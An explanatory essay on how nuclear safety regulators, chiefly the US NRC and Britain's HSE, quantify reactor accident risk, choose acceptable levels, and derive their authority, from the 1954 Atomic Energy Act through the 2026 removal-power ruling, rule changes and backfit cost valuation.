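# How nuclear safety regulators decide what risk is acceptable, and who authorized them

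## What an acceptable-risk decision is and who can make one

A nuclear power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in its core, which leaves intensely radioactive material in the fuel. Operators must keep cooling that fuel even after the reactor has shut down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape and harm people far from the plant. Designers can make such an accident very unlikely but not impossible, so every country that runs reactors has had to decide, openly or by default, how high a probability of one to accept.

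An acceptable-risk decision allows someone to impose a stated or implied chance of serious harm on people in return for a benefit, in this case electricity. Governments usually hand much of the decision to a nuclear safety regulator, the public body that licenses reactors, inspects them and can order changes. In the early decades, American officials approved plants that exposed the people living around them to some risk. They made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and checked that the plant could cope. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they did not directly ask how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were accepting. A method for quantifying it arrived only with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

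### How engineers express the risk

Accident frequency is measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about once a century on average, but any one plant could have one in its first year.

Severe accidents are too rare for engineers to calculate their frequency for a particular design from the historical record. Engineers estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure probabilities of a plant's parts and operators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's reactors, explained the procedure to lay readers in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. Analysts list the "initiating events", the first things that could go wrong, and draw what might follow from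 each as a branching diagram called an event tree. At each branch a safety system either works or fails. Analysts take many of the probabilities from failure records for similar equipment and use engineering judgment to estimate the rest. A full study of one design includes many thousands of sequences of events.

A very small tree is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactor's main feedwater pumps, which carry heat away in normal operation, fail once in ten years. The shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, and the single emergency pump fails once in 1,000 demands.

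| What happens after the main pumps fail | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down, emergency pump works | 0.1 × 0.99999 × 0.999 | about 0.0999 | No damage |
| Reactor shuts down, emergency pump fails | 0.1 × 0.99999 × 0.001 | about 0.0001 | Core damage |
| Reactor fails to shut down | 0.1 × 0.00001 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

The frequencies of the two damaging sequences add up to 0.000101, or about 1 in 10,000, per reactor-year. This is the part of the core damage frequency that comes from feedwater failures. In a real assessment, analysts repeat the calculation for broken pipes, lost electricity supplies, fires and so on, and add the results.

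Nearly all of the risk here comes from failure of the one emergency pump. A designer who adds a second, identical pump can multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 only if the two pumps fail independently. On that assumption, both fail once in a million demands, and the frequency of that sequence falls to 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. But if one pump failure in twenty has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the loss of a shared electricity supply, both fail about once in 20,000 demands. The frequency is then roughly 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, fifty times the designer's figure. HSE explained that this is why an assessor may demand that one emergency system run on electricity and the other on steam.

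Some parts of the risk estimate cannot be measured. Analysts have reasonable data on operators' slips and lapses, but very little on the rarer case of a crew that misunderstands the state of its plant. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread their instruments and suspended the emergency core cooling. HSE judged that good design could keep such influences from raising the probability of a large release by as much as a factor of ten, and the estimate depends heavily on that judgment. HSE also warned readers not to take a figure like 1 in a million literally. It used the figure to mean a chance about a hundred times smaller than a person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, which was around 1 in 10,000.

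### Individual risk and societal risk

The risk that core damage poses to a person depends on how often it releases radioactive material and how likely that release is to kill them. Suppose the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails in one of every ten core-damage accidents, and the nearest resident would then receive a dose of 200 millisieverts. The British average from natural sources is about 2 a year. Radioactive material would escape about once in 100,000 reactor-years. HSE assumed 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert, so the release would give this resident a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal cancer. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of a release gives an individual risk, the yearly chance that the plant kills a given person, of 1 in 10 million, which is about the risk of death by lightning.

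Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people. If 20,000 people downwind would each receive 50 millisieverts, the same factor predicts 50 deaths, so the plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 50 people. If the plant were beside a city where a million people would receive that dose, the predicted deaths would rise to 2,500, even though the nearest resident's risk would be the same.

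The two measures can move in opposite directions. Griesmeyer and Okrent (1980), in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, gave the example of coal power stations, where taller chimneys reduced illness nearby more cheaply than cleaner flue gas did, but spread the pollution over more people and added to acid rain far away.

Deaths are only part of what a society loses in a large accident. HSE listed abandoned land, the cost of the emergency, and shock and disruption to political life, but conceded that there were no agreed conventions for adding these together. It instead used simpler statements of the form "a chance of about x per year of an accident that kills about y people."

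### Measuring a risk and permitting it

An event tree can't determine whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. How large a risk is, how large it should be allowed to be, and which measures will reduce it to that level are separate questions. Engineering can largely answer the first and third. The second is about what some people may do to others, so data on pump failures can't answer it.

In practice people combine the three. A regulator who orders a second pump has chosen a measure and has also implicitly judged that the risk with one pump was too high. On a larger scale, Griesmeyer and Okrent pointed out that the American regulator perhaps had no authority to choose between nuclear power and other energy sources, but could force the choice by making its safety requirements strict enough. They also saw a drawback in prescribing equipment instead of a level of risk, because designers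 then have less reason to look for a better way to reach that level.

Measuring risk cannot be fully separated from deciding what risk is acceptable, because measurement also involves value judgments. For example, someone has to decide whether a cancer thirty years from now counts the same as a death tomorrow. The US National Academies have cautioned that judgment pervades any understanding of risk. Still, an analyst who misjudges how likely a pump is to fail makes a different kind of mistake from an official who permits too much risk, and different people can correct each mistake.

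Permitted levels also differ in legal force. If the level is a limit, the regulator must refuse a plant that exceeds it, whatever the cost. If it is a goal, a plant that misses it may keep running. A duty to reduce risk requires even an operator well within the limit to keep making improvements until they cost too much for what they achieve. This duty is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in Britain and usually ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") in the United States and internationally.

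In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the American regulator, tentatively proposed all of these at once. According to the NRC, the committee's rules on reactor damage and on deaths each paired an upper limit with a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year, and the goal was fewer than 2. The limit matched the low end of the estimated 10 to 200 deaths from pollution when coal generates the same electricity. Even a plant that met these numbers would have had to spend up to $1 million for each further cancer death it could avert, and $5 million for each early death. The committee's goal for large-scale melting of the fuel was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the imaginary reactor above would narrowly miss because of feedwater failures alone.

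### Where a permitted level might come from

The committee based its approach on coal, but others had used different starting points. The best-known early proposal came in 1967 from F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. He drew a line on a graph of accident frequency against accident size, measured by the amount of iodine-131, a volatile radioactive fission product, that would escape. Accidents above the line were too frequent for their size. On logarithmic scales the line had a slope of −1.5, according to Griesmeyer and Okrent, so an accident that released ten times as much had to be about 32 times rarer. Large accidents therefore had to contribute less to the expected harm than small ones. Farmer also suggested an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor conforming to the line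 would pose to any individual, and suggested that it would be negligible.

Farmer's line takes no account of how many people live nearby, so the same point on the graph may stand for very different numbers of deaths. It also limits each accident separately, so a reactor with many possible accidents just under the line could be more dangerous than a reactor with one just over it, though Farmer expected only a few to lie close. *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, by Beninson and Lindell, used such curves only to rule out particular foreseen risks, not to declare everything beneath them acceptable. Later British papers redrew Farmer's line with a slope of −1, so that an accident ten times larger had to be only ten times rarer. This removed the extra strictness towards large accidents and changed the risk the public would have to accept.

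At the same 1967 symposium, Adams and Stone, two engineers from Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed using mortality tables to judge what risk is acceptable. Death rates differ between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland, and they argued that an added risk smaller than those differences would be inappreciable and therefore acceptable. They left it to the government to set the number.

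In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so accident records could serve as evidence of its preferences. Economists call this "revealed preference". Starr drew three rough regularities from the records. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, and people seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

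Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed the same data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the neat relationships mostly did not hold. Part of the cube law was based on miners' pay. Once they subtracted $2 an hour as the wage for the work itself, risk rose roughly linearly with the remaining pay. Starr's voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. The involuntary ones fitted a power of about 6, based on three data points, after they dropped a fourth that Starr had placed arbitrarily. Because the two fitted lines crossed, Otway and Cohen called any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. They added that Starr had qualified his results properly, but that other people were relying on them too heavily.

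Better data would not have rescued the method, in my reading of the dispute's logic, from a more basic difficulty.

The argument is that if people have lived with a risk, they agreed to it. Griesmeyer and Okrent objected that this works only if the past is a fair guide to the future and people knew the risks they were running, and neither is generally true. The level of a risk also depends on the relative political power of those who benefit and those who are exposed. A town may live beside a dangerous factory only because its residents had no way to stop it.

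In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with colleagues, had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, rate 30 activities and technologies for their risk, their benefit and the risk that would be acceptable. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against the view that current risks are accepted ones. Besides the number of deaths, their answers depended on factors such as how much people dreaded a hazard, whether they could control it and whether they had consented to it. Nuclear power does badly on nearly all such factors, and Griesmeyer and Okrent noted that people saw it as new, dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic.

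Seventy-six members of one organization do not represent the public, and the wording and order of survey questions can shift the answers. Griesmeyer and Okrent also feared that a regulator who followed perceptions alone would spend safety money in the wrong places and leave some risks higher than necessary. They thought experts were fallible too, and tended to underestimate risks. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argued that setting policy eventually requires someone's judgment, even when statistics are plentiful. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide written for the American regulator, called acceptable-risk decisions an essential step in managing technology, but neither this point nor the need for judgment settles whose judgment should count.

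### Who can settle it

Farmer, Starr and the psychologists could propose a level or a way of finding one, but they could not bind anyone to it. That takes authorization, the legal or democratic act by which a body gains the right to decide. Several kinds of body have claimed a part in the decision:

- A legislature can write a level into law or delegate the choice. The US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 and, as NRC notes, left the term undefined. A quarter of a century later, a speaker at a two-day meeting before the 96th U.S. Congress was still asking how legislators could weigh risks against benefits wisely.
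- A regulator can set numbers of its own and apply them plant by plant through licenses.
- A minister may appoint the regulator's members or overrule it. In Britain a Secretary of State could direct HSE in a specific matter.
- A court can strike down a license, or rule on who had the right to grant it. Germany's Constitutional Court has also ruled that citizens must bear a residual risk, the risk left over after all required precautions.
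- A public inquiry hears evidence and objections in the open, but normally it can only recommend.
- An electorate can vote for or against nuclear power in a referendum, usually with no risk figure on the ballot.
- A foreign state may have citizens within reach of an accident and no say in the license. It can protest, negotiate or go to court.

Expertise and authority do not always sit in the same place. HSE, a body of inspectors and scientists, wrote that the final judgment on a risk was not for experts alone and belonged to the people who had to bear it. A level can rest on careful calculation by officials whom nobody asked to choose it, or on a clear popular vote that named no level at all. To tell such cases apart, one has to ask the same things of each decision:

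1. What level did the body choose, and was it a limit, a goal, a duty to reduce risk, or something left unstated?
2. How did the body derive it?
3. Who made the choice?
4. What legal or democratic authority did they have to make it?
5. Who could challenge the decision afterwards, and by what means?

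## The 1974 division of the US Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and licensed reactors.

Congress created the AEC in 1946, when nuclear technology was a government monopoly and weapons were the priority. It gave the commission five members with staggered five-year terms. Legislators believed that a group deliberating would make better policy on so large a matter than a single administrator, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984).

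### One agency with three jobs

By 1954 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian nuclear power. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the Atomic Energy Act of that year mostly to this concern for leadership and prestige, since nobody expected the country to need nuclear electricity soon. Congress opened the technology to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing to make weapons, encouraging a commercial industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Combining these jobs made practical sense because most of the people who understood reactors already worked for the AEC or its laboratories.

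The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power soon affected its job of regulating it. The agency offered companies subsidies, free research in its laboratories and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. To keep projects moving, the AEC licensed each plant in two steps. A company could get a construction permit while safety questions were still open if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose "undue risk". It then needed a second license to operate the plant. The chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told Congress in 1956 that finding a hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

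Much of the pressure for speed came from Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, had a Democratic majority that thought private industry was moving too slowly. Two committee members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants, each of a different design, but the bill narrowly failed.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The advisory committee had reservations about its safety, but the AEC granted the permit anyway. Despite their impatience, members of the Joint Committee were furious. In 1957 Congress wrote the advisory committee into law, made its reports on reactor applications public and required a public hearing on each application, but left the AEC responsible for promoting nuclear power.

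### How the AEC lost its credibility

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that let its licensing boards ignore those effects unless someone raised them, and accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the AEC's interpretation made a mockery of the law, and ordered the agency to weigh environmental effects itself in every case.

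In the Calvert Cliffs case, which did not concern accidents, a court found that the AEC had too narrowly interpreted a duty that would have slowed licensing. James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman a few weeks later, declined to appeal and told the industry that his agency would act as a referee.

The dispute over emergency core cooling concerned accidents in which a main cooling pipe breaks and the system must flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had once counted on the containment building as a last barrier, but by the late 1960s its advisers doubted that the containment of a large plant could hold a melted core, so the emergency cooling had to work. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim criteria for the system in June 1971. When opponents raised the issue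 in one licensing case after another, the AEC moved it to a single national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety work, cross-examined AEC staff there. It emerged that two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against relying on the interim criteria. Engineers at the AEC's own laboratories shared their doubts, and some described pressure from superiors to keep quiet. The regulators also relied for research on the division that developed new reactors, and that division had moved money from safety work on existing designs to the breeder reactor. Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, had also pressed for attention to safety, and he lost his post in 1973. He later recalled an influential congressman on the Joint Committee telling him that if he was so worried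 about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the criteria. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, but the critics thought this change was inadequate. The hearing never established that the cooling would fail, and larger tests in Idaho after 1978 went better than the models had predicted. But people outside the AEC had learned that it could leave its own specialists' views out of its assurances.

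### What Congress changed and what it kept

The 1973 oil embargo added a different reason to split the commission, because the Nixon administration wanted one research agency for all energy sources. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. Weapons, research and promotion went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and safety went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

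| | AEC from 1954 | NRC from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Weapons, promotion, safety | Licensing and safety |
| Members | Five, with staggered five-year terms | Five, with staggered five-year terms |
| Party balance | No rule | At most three from one party |
| Grounds for removal by the president | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance |
| Safety standard | "Adequate protection", undefined | "Adequate protection", undefined |

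Much of what people now call the NRC's independence therefore predates the NRC. The AEC's members had the same terms and protection from dismissal, and these had not stopped them from favoring the industry. The 1974 division separated regulation from the promotion of nuclear power and limited how many commissioners could belong to one party. President Truman's first five commissioners, four Republicans and an independent, would have exceeded that limit.

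The last row of the table matters most for the question of acceptable risk. Congress concluded that the wrong body had been judging what was safe enough and gave the job to a better-designed one, but it did not specify how much risk was acceptable. It had some excuse, since the Reactor Safety Study existed only as a draft in August 1974, and a number written into law that autumn might have looked wrong within a few years. Still, the statute gave unelected commissioners the authority to make a decision that elected legislators had avoided.

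### The verdict after Three Mile Island

Most of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC's regulatory staff, and they largely kept their old habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported that October that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the agency could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It partly blamed a settled belief that the plants were already safe enough. Separating regulation from promotion would not cure this, because officials could hold that belief without any duty to promote reactors.

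Kemeny's commission also thought that having five commissioners run the NRC left nobody in charge. It proposed a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. The NRC accepted much of the criticism of its work and issued no new operating licenses until early 1980. Carter replaced the chairman but kept the five-member body, and in 1980 he gave the chairman more power over the staff and in emergencies. Kemeny's commission wanted presidential control of nuclear safety because it thought regulation had been too weak, which shows that the idea does not appeal only to people who want less regulation.

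### Presidential direction since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and eighteen to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. Trump also set deadlines for licensing decisions, told the NRC to cut its advisory committee to the legal minimum, and asked it to reconsider ALARA. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the term is already missing from the March 2026 rule for advanced reactors. The order's stated aim was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

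Three weeks later the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran to 2029. It cited none of the three statutory grounds for removal. Hanson said his removal was without cause and contrary to law, while the White House said the president could remove anyone who exercised his executive authority.

A year later, the Supreme Court largely adopted the White House's theory in a case about another agency. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members had the same protection against removal, in the same words. The Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) because it considered the FTC's work more like that of a legislature or court than that of the executive. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.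 Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that officials who use it act for him, and that he must therefore be able to remove them. Roberts considered the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue in federal court all executive.

The ruling decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says similar clauses at dozens of other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, that the ruling does not explicitly end the protection of the federal energy commissioners, and that it remained to be seen whether a president would fire one and whether that person would sue.

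The NRC's clause formally has the same standing, but it seems unlikely to survive a challenge. The agency issues binding rules, grants and withholds licenses, imposes fines and hears disputes over its own decisions. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing a tradition that goes back to the first national banks. Nuclear regulation has no tradition that old. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. She added that a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every member of the other party.

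Congress can respond with quorum rules, supermajority votes and the Senate's power to withhold confirmations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NRC already needs three members present to do business, so a president who removed all its members would also stop it from issuing licenses.

### The argument over accountability

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans welcomed the ruling, saying it made government accountable to the voters who elect the president, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicize regulation, including that of nuclear energy.

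The democratic argument deserves more weight in this field than it usually gets. From 1975 to 2025, the officials who decided what risk to impose on millions of people held fixed terms that no election could cut short. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and fire. He also argued that agencies shielded from the president are still exposed to politics because they tend to fall under the influence of Congress. The AEC's early history supports this second point. The law protected its members from dismissal, but the Joint Committee still pressed them hard to get reactors built.

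Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence. They usually choose the chair, they shape the budget, and they can remove a member who neglects the job. Protection from dismissal at will gave commissioners some room to use their expertise and judgment against the president's wishes. As an example, Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had resisted efforts to favor coal in Trump's first term, though she strongly doubted that it would do so again.

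Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the agencies' broad powers remained and now belonged to the president. Congress might never have granted them on those terms, and it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take them back, because the president can veto any attempt. "Adequate protection" is one such broad grant. In 1974 Congress left the phrase open for a body that it believed the president could not command.

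I think the accountability argument is sound in principle but doesn't fit what has happened at the NRC. The president can now probably dismiss the commissioners and has also set a target of quadrupling nuclear capacity, so one office again has authority over both promotion and safety, as the AEC did in 1954. Voters can remove a president, which they could never do to the AEC, but they choose one on hundreds of issues, and a plant licensed this year may run for sixty years. The president would also be more accountable if he had to state how much accident risk he accepts. Executive Order 14300 sets deadlines and a capacity target but no acceptable accident frequency.

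### The rules of 2026

The changes that followed the president's order also stem from the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which had already passed with large majorities from both parties. In it, Congress told the NRC to license more efficiently and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) cites both the Act and the order as reasons to loosen the procedure for hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects.

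A rule published on November 3, 2026 changes how the NRC handles contested hearings, in which neighbors, states or campaign groups challenge an application. The challenger files a "contention", a specific claim that the application is deficient, and a licensing board decides whether to hear it. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule is the largest change to the NRC's procedures since 2004 and applies to proceedings announced from December 3. It assigns each case to one of three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. Boards can extend their deadlines for ruling on contentions only in extraordinary circumstances.

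Until now, hearings waited for the staff to finish its technical review. Under the new rule, they start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, thought this could be within weeks. An objector may therefore have to argue the case before seeing the staff's conclusions. The NRC has also stopped requiring its staff to compile a hearing file, and anyone who raises a new issue after a set date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

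On the other hand, hearings had often taken years, and an early hearing can expose a problem while the design is still easy to change. The NRC did not change the rules on who may object. After public comments, it dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers and another to make objectors argue the merits before a board had admitted their contentions. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule preserved public participation. The formal right to object is nearly unchanged, but objectors now need to prepare faster and with more money to use it well.

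Another rule, from October 22, bears directly on the separation that Congress made in 1974. It lets companies applying for a commercial license reuse analyses and test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional role, and critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the concern that the change could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC replied that it had delegated nothing and would still review every application independently. The rigor of those reviews will depend on the staff who do them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people,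 and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions.

On November 17 the NRC took up a new rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts the AEC had overridden in 1956. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the rule limits the committee to reviews the NRC considers legally required and issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The NRC would no longer have to send it license renewal applications. The committee would also lose its regular review of the agency's safety research, and its right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask it for a particular study.

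Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, has defended the rule as consistent with its mission. Few people would miss the committee's repeat reviews of routine paperwork, but its right to raise a subject uninvited is harder to replace, because the commissioners are unlikely to request a study of a problem they have not noticed. The NRC estimates the rule's savings at less than $400,000 a year.

The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would write the president's instruction about the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

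## "Adequate protection" in US law and the backfit cases

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows a reactor license only if the regulator finds that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, Congress left the agency to use its technical expertise to decide what the term meant in practice. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that designers had to reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but it did not define "acceptable".

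Labor unions, neighbors of planned reactors and campaign groups asked the courts to define "adequate protection", but judges mostly declined. In 1987, however, a court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. That ruling still governs what the NRC can order an existing plant to do.

### The courts leave the choice to the agency

In 1956, the AEC approved construction of the fast breeder on Lake Erie, near Detroit, despite its advisers' reservations. Labor unions argued that the AEC could not let a company build the reactor until the agency had found that it would be safe to run. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). Justice William Brennan accepted that, under the AEC's two-step licensing, this finding could wait for the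 operating license, partly because Congress knew of the practice and had left it alone.

Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the agency would tend to favor the company over the public, because no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that never runs. The plant got its operating license. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though little radioactive material escaped.

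Paul Siegel, a Florida resident, objected to two reactors planned at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Because Cuba was close by, he wanted the AEC to make the company show that the reactors could withstand an enemy attack. The AEC refused to consider this, reasoning that defending the country was the military's job and that no utility could practicably build a power station to withstand modern weapons. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. It called the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency and how little it prescribed about how to carry it out. The AEC could therefore decide which dangers to consider when judging whether a plant's protection was adequate.

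In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), opponents of the Maine Yankee plant argued that complying with the regulations was not enough for a license, because some risk would remain. The D.C. Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act did not require "absolute or perfect assurances", and that neither technology nor public policy allowed for such a standard. Requiring zero risk would have closed every reactor in the country. The court did not say how much risk the Act permits.

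In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations. The meaning of the phrase is therefore spread across many technical rules on pipes, pumps and power supplies, and a resident can't look up how much risk the government has accepted on her behalf.

These rulings date from decades when judges gave agencies considerable room to interpret their own statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves, but recognized that Congress can authorize an agency to define a term. "Adequate protection" looks like such a term, so the old rulings probably stand. The NRC may still have to explain its choices more fully. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes an article by George Joslin and colleagues, who argue that under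 current law the agency is expected to justify how it handles uncertainty about radiation rather than count on judges to defer.

### The backfit rule and the two lawsuits

Engineers keep learning about reactors after the reactors start running. A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator imposes on a plant it has already approved. Each proposed backfit raises the question of whether the plant is no longer safe enough, or is safe enough but could be safer.

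The AEC adopted a backfit rule in 1970, but its staff seldom followed the formal procedure. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered many changes to plants. In response, utilities complained of poorly justified demands, and some engineers worried that constant modification was itself a hazard. In 1985 the NRC wrote a stricter rule. Before ordering a backfit, its staff had to show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justified the cost. They could skip this analysis if the plant did not meet an existing requirement, or if the NRC had to act at once to prevent an undue risk.

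The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Act barred the NRC from considering cost in its safety decisions. The NRC replied that it could consider cost but would not do so where adequate protection was at stake. One section of the Act requires the agency to ensure adequate protection, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) the appeals court in Washington held that the NRC cannot consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. Another section lets the agency go further to "minimize danger to life or property", and the court held that it may weigh cost there. The judges could not tell from the 1985 rule whether the NRC would keep cost out of decisions about adequate protection. They called the rule an exemplar of ambiguity, said they suspected the NRC had designed it that way, and struck it down.

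The NRC reissued the rule in 1988. It kept the cost test but added explicit exceptions for any backfit that adequate protection requires, including cases where the NRC redefines what level of protection is adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that because the NRC had never defined adequate protection, cost could still influence its decisions undetected. In 1989 the court upheld the new rule and accepted that the NRC could use technical judgment to decide case by case what adequate protection requires.

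| | Adequate protection | Improvements beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Status in the Act | A duty | A power the NRC may use |
| Test for a backfit | The NRC judges it necessary | Substantial extra protection that is worth its cost |
| Role of cost | None, except in choosing between methods that are all good enough | Can rule the backfit out |

The objection that failed in 1989 still has force, because a commissioner who thinks a measure is too expensive can vote that adequate protection does not require it and never mention money. A court would struggle to show that cost was the reason. A numerical definition would have made this harder to do, but it would also have tied the NRC to very uncertain risk estimates and might have kept it from acting on a hazard that nobody had yet quantified.

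### What an improvement is worth

To put a monetary value on an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC estimates how much radiation exposure it would prevent. It measures this in person-rem, the number of people exposed multiplied by their average dose in rem. One rem is 10 millisieverts, or about what the average person in Britain receives from natural background radiation in five years.

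Suppose a change would cut the frequency of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year at a plant with 20 years left to run. Each accident would expose the population to one million person-rem, for example a million people receiving 1 rem each. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Accidents averted over the plant's remaining life: 0.00001 × 20 = 0.0002.
2. Exposure averted: 0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 200 person-rem.
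3. Value of the change: 200 × $5,200 = $1.04 million.

The NRC set the price of $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, according to Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*. To get this figure, the agency multiplied $9 million, its value for preventing one death, by a risk of 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem. At that risk, the change in the example would avert about 0.12 deaths.

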